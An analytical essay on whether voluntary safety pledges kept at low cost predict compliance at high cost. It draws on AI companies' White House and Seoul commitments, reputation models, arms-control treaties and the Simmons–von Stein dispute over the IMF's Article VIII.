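# Whether voluntary safety commitments made when they are cheap predict compliance when they are costly

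## What the question is and how it can be tested

By 1994 a number of governments had told the United Nations which troops they could make available for peacekeeping at short notice. When the Security Council enlarged its mission in Rwanda in May of that year, during the genocide, none of them agreed to contribute. States and firms often promise troops, money, computing power, access for testers or restraint when the offer requires little sacrifice. The question is how likely a party is to comply when compliance requires a large sacrifice, given that it made or kept its promises when doing so required little.

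The answer matters for artificial intelligence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) observes that much of global AI policy consists of voluntary action by large companies. Some of the most important promises concern dangers that had not appeared when the companies signed.

### Terms, and four kinds of pledge

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law required. The cost of compliance is what the promiser gives up, in money, lives, time or competitive position, by keeping the promise when it falls due. Making the promise may take only a press release. Conditions are low-stakes when the cost of compliance is small and high-stakes when it is large. Follow-through means doing what one promised, in the amount and by the date promised. A government that pledges 5,000 soldiers by June and sends 2,000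 in October has followed through only in part.

Some promises are contingent commitments, which must be kept only if a stated event occurs, such as a war or the appearance of a dangerous capability in an AI model. The UN's stand-by roster was weaker than that. Laegreid notes in a chapter on the Rwanda mission that it gave UN officials a clearer view of the troops that might be available, but no guarantee that governments would commit them. On a strict reading, the governments that didn't send troops in 1994 broke no promise, but anyone who had planned around the roster was as badly off as if they had.

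There are two well-known ways to make a promise more believable. One is tying hands, which means exposing oneself to penalties for a later breach, for example through law, contract or reputation. The other is sinking costs, which means showing intent by bearing part of the expense in advance, as when a government buys the transport aircraft that a distant deployment would need.

Pledges also differ in what they demand and in what makes them hard to keep. Some promise resources, such as troops, money, vaccines or computing power. Outsiders can count what is delivered, and these pledges become harder to keep when the promiser needs the same resources at home.

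Pledges to test and disclose are common in AI. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Keeping such a promise takes only staff time and perhaps a few days' delay, unless a test finds a problem that would hold back a launch.

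A company that pledges to refrain or pause gives up little until it has to act on the pledge. In May 2024, the UK government announced that leading AI companies had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. A company gives up nothing under this promise until it has such a model, but then it may have to give up its most valuable product while its rivals carry on.

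The last kind is the pledge to help others, such as a promise to defend an ally or, among AI companies, to share information about dangers with competitors. Most of the benefit goes to others, so the promiser has less reason of its own to follow through. One document can mix several kinds of commitment, and a company may keep one and drop another, so a good record of giving testers access is weak evidence that the company would keep a promise to stop a launch.

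### Four obstacles to measurement

Many contingent commitments are never triggered, so they are neither kept nor broken. A low chance of being triggered also makes a commitment cheap to make. Suppose a company promises to shelve a product worth $5 billion under certain conditions, and thinks there is a 2% chance that those conditions will ever occur. The expected cost on the day it signs is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million. If the conditions do occur, the cost is the full $5 billion, and the executives who accepted an expected cost of $100 million have to decide again whether to go ahead.

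Whether a commitment applies may be open to dispute. The promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 applied to models more powerful overall than the then industry frontier, which the document illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and other named systems. Read literally, the promises placed no obligations on a company whose models trailed that frontier. Wang and colleagues record that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

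Scorers can also mistake a commitment that does not apply to a company for one the company has kept. Of the eight commitments in the White House document, the one on marking AI-generated audio and images scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, with 14 of 16 companies getting full credit. Half of the 16 made no audio or image models and so met the commitment "vacuously", in the study's word.

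Vague wording is the second obstacle. In 2023 the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children", without a standard for either. To score them, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote a test for each. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%). The researchers call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and traced many of them to ambiguity in the commitments. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations. Another team could defensibly have withheld the point because end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection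 of child sexual exploitation.

Outsiders cannot see some kinds of compliance. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and a zero meant that the search had found no sufficient documentation. Yet only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Some of the eleven may have had poor security, but others may have had good security and reasonably kept it private, because a full description of the defences would help an attacker. The scores can also favour a company that documents modest efforts well over one that does more but publishes less.

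The fourth obstacle is revision, a change to the text of a commitment before or when it falls due. A breach is a departure from the text in force, so a promiser who expects a commitment to be hard to keep can often avoid a breach by rewriting it first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rests on evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute is an advocacy group that has called for a pause in AI development, which may have influenced its reviewers' harsh view of these changes, but anyone can check whether the wording changed by comparing successive versions.

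A company can revise a safety commitment without backing away from it. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to government testing in 2024, and Axios reported that by May 2026 both had renegotiated those agreements to fit a new administration's directives. A company may also rewrite a threshold because it turned out to measure the wrong thing.

### One pledge, several verdicts

Whether a company counts as having kept a commitment can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a company promises, "Before we release any major new model, we will give an outside tester four weeks' access." It does so for nine releases. Shortly before the tenth, a rival announces a launch date. The company changes "four weeks' access" on its website to "adequate access", gives the tester six days, and releases the model.

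People who agree about what the company did can still disagree about whether it kept its promise. A scorer who applies the text in force on the day of release will record the promise as kept, since six days is arguably adequate. One who compares the two versions of the web page will record it as revised, and one who holds the company to what it first published will record it as broken. The company may add that the tenth model was a minor update, in which case the promise did not apply to it.

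For forecasting, it makes sense to measure compliance against the original text, because other people planned around it. Revisions should be recorded separately rather than all counted as breaches, with a note of what changed, when, and how burdensome compliance would have been at the time. Correcting a threshold two years before any model comes near it is weak evidence of bad faith. The evidence is much stronger if a company loosens a deadline in the week it begins to bind, even if lawyers can show that the company never departed from its policy.

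### Why a compliance rate is not enough

Under the original text, the invented company kept its promise nine times out of ten. Suppose the first nine models had to wait a month for the marketing department anyway, so four weeks of testing did not delay their release, while a four-week delay to the tenth would have lost the market to the rival. The company then complied every time testing caused no delay and broke its promise the one time a delay would have hurt it. If a delay to the next release would also hurt the company, the overall rate of 90% is a very poor forecast of whether it will test fully, though a single such case is weak evidence for any other number.

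The general relation is simple. Let *h* be the share of occasions on which compliance is costly, *L* the rate of follow-through on the cheap occasions and *H* the rate on the costly ones. The overall compliance rate *R* is then

*R* = (1 − *h*) × *L* + *h* × *H*.

The question is about *H*, the rate of compliance when compliance is costly, but a scorecard usually reports *R*, the rate across all occasions. If only 2% of occasions are costly and a party always complies on the rest, *R* will be 98% if it breaks every costly promise and 100% if it keeps them all. Measuring *H* therefore requires an estimate, for each case, of the cost of compliance when the promise fell due. This is often the hardest figure to get, because companies seldom publish what a delay or a refusal cost them.

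A second missing figure is what the party would have done without the promise. Parties tend to promise what they would have done anyway. This tendency, known as selection, makes promises look more effective than they are. On the day the White House commitments were announced, experts said the companies' existing practices already reflected them, according to the Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023). All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported on their models' capabilities, as promised, but a company selling a product has good reason to describe what it can do even without a promise.

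The effect of a promise is how often parties do what they promised, minus how often the same parties would have done it without promising. Nobody can observe the second rate directly, but researchers can estimate it from the parties' own conduct before they signed or from similar parties that did not sign. Both methods are difficult here because most of the leading American developers signed in 2023, leaving few comparable companies that did not, and the White House set up no system for recording what each signatory changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they did anything they would not otherwise have done.

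A related idea is depth, meaning how far a commitment requires a party to depart from what it would have done otherwise. If every company already publishes a technical summary, a promise to publish one will have 100% compliance and no effect. If half the signatories keep a promise to delay risky releases by three months, and none would have delayed them otherwise, compliance is only 50%, but the promise has raised the share of signatories that delay by 50 percentage points. Ranking the two promises by compliance rate would put the first above the second, even though only the second changed what companies did.

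If cautious companies are more likely to sign a safety commitment, a signature helps outsiders predict a company's behavior even when signing did not change it. But that caution may not last once the commitment becomes harder to keep. A company that tested its models because customers asked for it will probably keep testing while they ask, but if customers come to prefer speed, its past testing is a poor guide to what it will do.

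### The AI commitments, and three views

A frontier AI company is a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A safety framework is such a company's published policy stating which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The main commitments by AI companies are these:

- 21 July 2023: seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust; nine more had joined by July 2024.
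- From September 2023: frontier AI companies, beginning with Anthropic, published safety frameworks of their own, which they have since revised.
- 21 May 2024: 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- 29 September 2026: six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but its steps are voluntary. Its first deadlines are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), so it is too early to tell whether the signers will meet them.

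There are three competing views on whether such commitments predict later compliance. The first is that keeping a promise when it is easy is weak evidence that a party will keep it when it is hard, because even parties that don't mean their promises will keep them while doing so requires no sacrifice. The second is that making a promise changes later conduct, because a party that promises publicly then has a reputation to protect, as well as staff and routines built around the promise. The third is that compliance depends mainly on whether anyone can detect and punish a breach and on whether rivals are bound by the same restraint.

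## The view that cheap compliance says little about costly compliance

Most states comply with most of the treaties they sign, even though other governments seldom punish those that don't. The managerial school, a group of scholars who studied this record, concluded that cooperation between states needs little enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the compliance figures but rejected the conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may mostly choose ones that demand little of them. If so, high compliance is a poor guide to whether they would comply with a treaty that required sacrifice.

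Treaties are legally binding, so they aren't strictly voluntary commitments. But both sides in this dispute agree that few treaties are strongly enforced, and an unenforced treaty works much like a public pledge.

### Depth, and why deeper promises need stronger punishment

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with an invented school-board member who wants to know whether budget cuts harm school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an under-rehearsed orchestra will pick easier music, Haydn rather than Mahler, so she can't learn anything from counting mistakes until she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

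Depth is the treaty counterpart of difficulty. Ideally, Downs and colleagues would measure it as the share of the possible joint benefits that a treaty captures. Because that share is very hard to estimate, they instead measure how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway, using the situation at signing or the trend in earlier years as the baseline. The choice of baseline can matter a lot. If a country emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant, is on course to emit 91, and promises to emit no more than 90, it has promised a cut of ten tonnes from its level at signing but one tonne from its trend.

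They then use a model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements need stronger punishments. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement, and they consider cutting them by the same amount. The larger the agreed cut, the more each country gains if both comply, but the gain from cheating while the other complies grows faster. Each country therefore threatens to suspend the treaty for a set number of periods if it catches the other cheating. If future gains are discounted at 5% per period, the threat of a two-period suspension can sustain a 5% tariff cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the pay-offs the researchers chose, but the general point is that a country may comply with a small cut under a mild threat and still have reason to cheat on a large one.

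Arms control before the end of the Cold War fits this account well. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The next agreement, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Both governments could comply largely by carrying out their existing plans. Downs and colleagues make a similar case about the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, noting that most of the emissions reductions came before countries ratified it.

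Where agreements did become deeper, enforcement often became stronger too. Under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members had authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to cut trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless the members unanimously reject them. The same happened with oil tankers, which until 1978 discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit of oil at sea. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required separate ballast tanks, which were expensive, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day.

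The researchers selected these cases, so they cannot establish how often deep promises fail without enforcement. Exceptions include the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and the START agreement, which cut warheads by 40%. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these may be deep agreements that needed little enforcement, but they doubt it, because the baseline for judging depth comes from a Soviet system that no longer existed. Their doubt is reasonable, but a critic can make almost any kept promise look shallow by arguing afterwards that the party had come to want the same thing anyway. A fair test of the theory would require researchers to estimate depth before knowing whether the parties complied.

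Governments usually know roughly what a treaty will require when they sign it. Selection therefore works mainly by keeping them out of treaties that would require large changes in their behavior, and the high compliance rate shows little about what they do when a promise they have already made becomes harder to keep. An AI company that pledges to halt a dangerous project, by contrast, learns only after making the pledge how much it would have to give up.

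Trade policy comes closer to that situation. In ordinary years a government loses little by keeping its tariffs low. In a recession, or after a foreign competitor's breakthrough, domestic industries will offer politicians far more for protection. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders foresee this and set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when the pressure is great. If so, a government could keep its trade promises through ten years of growth and break them in the first year of a slump, with no change in its motives.

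### How much a party will give up to stay trusted

Simple algebra gives the largest sacrifice a self-interested party will make to keep its reputation. Let *c* be the cost of keeping today's promise and *B* the value per period of being trusted, for example through loyal customers or lighter regulation. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the party gives to the next period relative to the present one. Assume that everyone notices a breach and that nobody trusts the party again.

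If it breaks the promise, it saves *c* today and loses *B* in every later period. The loss in the next period counts for *δB* today, the loss in the period after that for *δ*²*B*, and so on. The total is

*δB* + *δ*²*B* + *δ*³*B* + … = [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × *B*.

The party therefore keeps its promise if

*c* ≤ [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × *B*.

With *B* = 1, a patient party with *δ* = 0.9 will bear a cost of up to 9, while an impatient one with *δ* = 0.5 will bear no more than 1. Both will keep every promise that costs 1. An outsider who has watched each of them keep a hundred such promises knows only that each has a limit of at least 1, which was already clear after the first. The outsider can tell them apart only by seeing whether they keep a promise that costs more than 1 and no more than 9. In this model, the most informative number in a party's record is therefore the highest cost it has borne.

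The limit can also fall without any change in the party's character. The weight *δ* reflects both patience and the chance that reputation will still matter in the next period. Suppose the patient company comes to believe that in each period there is a 40% chance that the race with its rivals will end for good, after which being trusted will be worth nothing. Its *δ* drops from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and its limit from 9 to about 1.2. If it is sure that the race will end before the next period, its limit is zero, although its earlier record is the same in all three cases.

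The formula assumes that people always notice a breach and never forgive it. If they forgive it after a while, or fail to notice it, the party has less to lose and the limit is lower. A 50% chance of going undetected halves the patient company's limit from 9 to 4.5. Fines would raise the limit, and so would a sincere wish to avoid harm, which the formula leaves out.

### How far a kept promise should change a forecast

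Outsiders rarely know a party's limit, but they can revise a rough guess as they watch it behave. To illustrate the view with invented numbers, suppose 30% of parties are steadfast and 70% are opportunists. Steadfast parties keep 99% of cheap promises and 95% of costly ones, while opportunists keep 95% of cheap promises but only 20% of costly ones.

After a party keeps one cheap promise, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is steadfast as

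(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.297 / 0.962 ≈ 31%.

The table below shows the same calculation for other records. The last column gives the chance that the party will keep its next costly promise.

| What outsiders have seen | Chance that the party is steadfast | Chance that it keeps the next costly promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 43% |
| One cheap promise kept | 31% | 43% |
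| Ten cheap promises kept | 39% | 49% |
| One costly promise kept | 67% | 70% |
| One cheap promise broken | 8% | 26% |

A party would have to keep 38 cheap promises in a row to move the estimate as far as keeping one costly promise would. Even that assumes the promises are independent, meaning that keeping one doesn't make a party of a given kind more likely to keep the next. If the same office produces ten safety reports by the same routine, they provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence than ten.

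Nearly everyone keeps promises that are easy to keep, so keeping one is weak evidence of good faith, but breaking one is strong evidence of bad faith, as the bottom row shows. An outsider who ignored these promises altogether would miss the most useful evidence they provide, which is when someone breaks one.

A party's record also tends to look better than its conduct. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a seller who describes goods to buyers, and assumes that honest descriptions always enter the record but false ones do so only if someone detects them. Suppose that outsiders likewise miss half of all broken cheap promises. Ten cheap promises that appear to have been kept then raise the chance that a party is steadfast from 30% to only 34%, compared with 39% if outsiders detected every broken promise.

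### Building trust in order to spend it

The opportunists in this example don't consider what others will infer from their behavior. A shrewder opportunist would honor easy promises because other people treat doing so as evidence.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this possibility. Someone must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can only be judged from their actions. An enemy then has good reason to act like a friend on small matters, because a reputation for honesty will make a later lie effective. Once a single betrayal would bring in more than continued trust is worth, the enemy gains more by "cashing in" on that reputation. This is the same comparison as in the repeated-game condition, except that the enemy has been waiting for a large enough *c*. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), models of this kind typically have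 a period of building trust before the exploitation that destroys it.

Such a plan can work even when everyone knows that the relationship will end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of doubt about a player's motives can be enough to make early reputation-building worthwhile. Without that doubt, betrayal in the last round would be certain, so good behavior in the round before would earn no trust, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

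In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) adapted their analysis to a simple example. A board has to fill a post for five terms. A dull, safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board in each term. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. For a single term it would choose the safe candidate, because a one-in-three chance of 1 is worth less than 0.5.

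The calculation changes over five terms. An able candidate who doesn't share the board's aims gets 3 for each term in which he holds the post and follows his own policy, 2 if he holds it and follows the board's, and 1 if he is out of the post and does as he likes. He does better to give up 1 now by following the board's policy than to lose 2 later by being out of the post. In Salonen and Wiberg's solution, the board appoints him for the first four terms. He follows its policy for three terms, follows it with 50% probability in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth.

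After three terms the candidate's record is perfect, but the board should still put the chance that he shares its aims at one in three, where it began, because a disloyal candidate would have behaved the same way. Good behavior in the fourth term raises the chance to one in two, because a disloyal candidate would have behaved well in that term only half the time. Good behavior is evidence of loyalty only in periods when a disloyal candidate would have been tempted to misbehave.

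In that example every term matters equally, and the temptation comes from the approaching end. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) lets the stakes vary between rounds. In the model, an adviser reports facts to a decision-maker who may be secretly biased. In one solution the first rounds have nothing at stake, so a biased decision-maker behaves impeccably in them and keeps her reputation "at zero cost". The adviser learns nothing about her from these rounds, however many there are.

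### What the view takes for granted

The argument holds only if parties behave almost alike when compliance is cheap and very differently when it is costly. If the opportunists in the numerical example kept only 50% of their cheap promises instead of 95%, a record of cheap compliance would be an excellent guide to whether a party is steadfast. One kept promise would raise the chance of this from 30% to 46%, and ten would raise it above 99%.

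It is an empirical question which assumption is closer to the truth. A calculating opportunist of Sobel's kind would keep nearly every cheap promise, but a careless or disorganised one would not. Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on the White House commitments, and the scores varied widely, which suggests that real companies differ even when compliance is cheap. But part of that variation reflects how much each company publishes.

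The division into two kinds of party is also too simple. Sobel assumed that the honest party always tells the truth. In a later model by Pei, all sellers can gain from betraying their customers, but they differ in how costly they find it to behave well. If every party has a limit on the cost it will bear to keep a promise, seeing it keep moderately costly promises is valuable evidence. If that limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the chance that the party would keep a promise costing 8 is 30%. Seeing it keep promises that cost 1 doesn't change that figure, but seeing it keep one that costs 5 rules out limits below 5 and raises the chance to 50%.

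The most serious problem with this view is that competence, as well as motive, may affect both cheap and costly compliance. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models when people should delegate decisions to an AI system, treats honesty and ability as separate traits, and the same distinction applies to companies and governments. Suppose all parties act in good faith, but only half are competent. The competent half keep 99% of cheap promises and 80% of costly ones, while the other half keep 60% and 30%. Keeping ten cheap promises would raise the chance that a party keeps a costly one from 55% to about 80%. If competence explains most failures, an argument about hidden motives can't establish how well cheap compliance predicts costly compliance.

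The managerial school attributed most breaches to unclear rules, limited capacity or events beyond a government's control. Downs and colleagues offer a partial reply by checking whether those explanations fit prominent cases. In international fisheries, rich states were often among the main violators, although they could have afforded to monitor their own fleets. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues call the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, also had the most compliance problems. Lack of capacity cannot plausibly explain why Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, or why the United States converted two warships into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000.

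Competence probably matters more for some promises than for others. Running a rigorous safety test takes skill, so a company that tests well when there is no hurry has at least shown that it could do so under pressure. Competence matters much less for a promise to postpone a launch, which takes very little skill.

The view would be refuted if keeping cheap promises turned out to predict costly compliance well among parties of similar competence. A test would need promises that became costly for reasons the parties hadn't foreseen, so that they couldn't have avoided signing the hard ones. It would compare parties that had kept many cheap promises with similar parties that had no record, judge both against the original text, and ensure that neither group faced heavier penalties or weaker rivals. On the invented numbers above, after ten cheap promises the first group should keep about 49% of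 its costly promises and the second about 43%. If the real figures were 90% and 45%, the view would be wrong, and twenty cases in each group would probably be enough to show it. Confirming a gap as small as six points would take many hundreds.

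## The view that promising changes later conduct

Making a promise may change how a party later behaves. When a government signs an agreement, it assigns officials to carry it out, other governments make plans that rely on it, and domestic critics can cite it if the government breaks it. If enough of these effects last until compliance becomes burdensome, the party will behave better than its motives when it signed would suggest.

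The best-known statement of this view is Chayes and Chayes's *On Compliance* (1993). They were leading members of the managerial school, which held that treaties need management more than punishment.

### Why a breach may not be a betrayal

Chayes and Chayes assumed that states have a general tendency to comply, and defended the assumption as more useful than its opposite to anyone trying to improve compliance. They didn't claim to have measured how often states comply. They thought nobody could, since there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The nearest thing to a count in their article comes from the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient and compliance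 was seriously in question. Such cases seem to be rare, but the count doesn't show how often the United States kept its word in them.

Chayes and Chayes thought that states seldom break treaties on purpose and that most breaches come from ambiguity, incapacity or delay. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, for example, required each side to put its early-warning radars along the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and whether that was a breach was open to argument. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help. Compliance will also look poor for years when a treaty requires a country to rebuild an industry,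 even if the country is doing what it promised as fast as it can.

Punishment does little about any of these causes. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and may not work, whereas clearer rules, technical help and realistic deadlines address the cause. When the Soviet Union built another radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, the United States protested for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

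The radar case supports Chayes and Chayes less than it first appears to. Some observers thought that the earlier, ambiguous sites had been a test, and that American silence about them encouraged the Soviet Union to go further. The United States also made progress on later arms agreements depend on a solution, which is pressure even if it isn't a sanction. And Chayes and Chayes concede that states "may know they can violate their treaty commitments in a crunch". Their account of ambiguity, incapacity and delay mostly explains why parties fall short in ordinary times. To explain why a party would keep a promise in a crunch, the view needs some way for the promise itself to affect what the party does.

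### Four routes from promise to conduct

The most familiar explanation is that an act does more damage to a party's reputation if it breaks a promise. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence without having signed a treaty against it, the United States would have made some limited military or political reply. Building the same system in breach of the treaty, they argue, would have damaged relations on every subject for a long time.

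The largest sacrifice a party will make to stay trusted is [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × *B*, the formula given earlier, where *B* is the value of being trusted per period. Suppose a public promise raises *B* from 1 to 1.5 because more people are watching. The limit then rises from 9 to 13.5 for a patient party with *δ* = 0.9, but only from 1 to 1.5 for an impatient party with *δ* = 0.5. A promise therefore adds the least restraint when a party cares little about the future.

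Promises can also have legal consequences. Treaties become part of domestic law in the United States and many other countries, which gives lawyers a say in decisions that soldiers or ministers would otherwise make alone. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers argued that the United States could lawfully use force against the Soviet missiles only with the approval of the Organization of American States, a regional body. Chayes and Chayes believe that this contributed to President Kennedy's decision to begin with a naval quarantine rather than an air strike. The example would be strong evidence, given the high stakes, but they don't claim that the legal advice decided the matter, and Abram Chayes was not a neutral witness, since he was the department's chief lawyer at the time. A voluntary pledge usually gives lawyers a much weaker basis for legal objections.

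Promising also changes later conduct in a third way, through staff and routines. Organisations can't constantly reconsider every decision, so they follow the existing rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. An official who wants to break a promise has to persuade colleagues whose job is to keep it. In the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, many of the officials at its meetings had drafted the rules themselves and would have found a violation personally embarrassing.

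A compliance routine can help keep a government to its promise, but the staff who run it can also become skilled at finding ways around that promise. The Reagan administration's programme for missile defence in space illustrates both. Congress insisted that tests stay within the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty, so the Defense Department set up a special legal unit to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied those rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably have objected if the Soviet Union had run similar tests.

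The last way a promise could change later conduct is through a felt duty to keep it. Chayes and Chayes infer this duty from the care governments take over treaties, since governments wouldn't spend years negotiating words they expected everyone to ignore. That care suggests a sense of duty, but a government that cared only about its reputation would negotiate just as carefully.

These routes may not work equally well as promises become more expensive to keep. Breaking a routine is about as embarrassing, and overruling a compliance office takes about as much effort, whether a company could gain $1 million or $5 billion by breaking its word. That embarrassment or effort may be decisive in the first case and trivial in the second. Reputational damage and legal penalties, by contrast, can grow with the seriousness of the breach.

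### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

The best-known attempt to measure whether promises change governments' behavior concerns access to foreign currency. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) choose whether and when to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. They can't formally withdraw their acceptance, but the IMF rarely punishes governments that break the rule. The promise is easy to keep when foreign currency is plentiful, but keeping it during a payments crisis may drain a government's reserves.

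Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw data, which von Stein later tabulated, signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years (26%), while other members did so in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). Much of that 50-percentage-point gap could exist because richer or more stable countries are more likely to sign. Simmons therefore used a regression to compare countries with similar growth, reserves, trade conditions and recent history of restrictions. The estimated chance of restrictions was 87% for a country that had not signed and 69% for an otherwise identical signatory, a difference of 18 points.

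The difference peaked at about 27 points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, fell to about 2 points after five years, and had vanished by the sixth. Simmons thinks reputation explains this pattern, because investors doubt a government that has only just opened its economy, and one that has made a formal promise tries harder to convince them. By the sixth year, hardly any country restricts payments, with or without a promise. She also found that signatories with a strong rule of law complied far more often. Moving from 2.3 to 5.7 on a six-point scale cut the estimated chance of a breach by 45 points, perhaps because such countries had better reputations to protect.

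Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. The IMF generally urges a country to accept Article VIII only after it has removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. During those years, their behaviour was not statistically distinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. One would expect this pattern if governments first decide to open their economies and then sign because they have done so.

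Ordinary regression can adjust for growth or reserves because economists measure them, but nobody measures a government's determination to liberalise. Von Stein's model allows for such hidden causes. In simplified form, a country signs if

*wγ* + *μ* > 0

and restricts payments if

*xβ* + *ε* > 0.

Here *w* and *x* stand for the measured conditions, *γ* and *β* for their weights, and *μ* and *ε* for everything unmeasured. A country determined to liberalise has a high *μ*, which makes it likely to sign, and a low *ε*, which makes it unlikely to restrict. If *μ* and *ε* are negatively correlated across countries, a regression that ignores the correlation will overstate the effect of signing, because it will include restraint that came from the country's determination. Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signatories, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, and −0.34 for other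 countries, which could be.

She fitted separate equations for how signatories and non-signatories behave, then estimated how signing would have changed an average non-signatory's chance of restricting payments. Signing reduced that chance by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted its restrictions, and by almost nothing from the second year on. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard method had attributed to signing. On this account, Article VIII mainly screens countries, because signing takes enough effort to keep out governments that don't intend to comply. If the conditions that led a country to sign disappeared, the promise would do little to keep it compliant.

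Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If governments expect a breach to harm them, only those that intend to comply will sign, and the expected harm will also restrain them afterwards. Good behaviour before signing may itself be an effect of the treaty, if governments improve their record in order to be able to sign. Von Stein had anticipated this last argument, pointing out that countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse later, which would be surprising if they were trying to build a lasting reputation.

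The statistical part of the reply is stronger. Von Stein's equation for who signs included a marker for the years after signing, which identifies signatories perfectly. This type of model has no valid solution when it includes such a variable, and hers put the chance of signing above 99.9999% for 1,232 observations. Simmons and Hopkins reran the model with the hidden correlations set to zero, which removes the correction for selection. The estimated effect rose only from 10 to 14 points in the first year and from 13 to 16 in the second. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each allowed for the time since a country's last restrictions.

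They also tried a method that relies less on such choices. For 66 countries around the time they signed, they looked for others that had imposed restrictions equally often in the previous four years and were similar in income, trade, reserves, openness to capital and many other respects. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions the following year by 24.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1.

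| Comparison | How much less often signatories restricted payments |
|---|---|
| Raw data, no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons, adjusting for measured conditions | 18 points on average, with a peak of about 27 |
| Von Stein, also modelling hidden causes | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 17.7 points in the year of signing (interval −0.7 to 35.6), 24.2 in the next |

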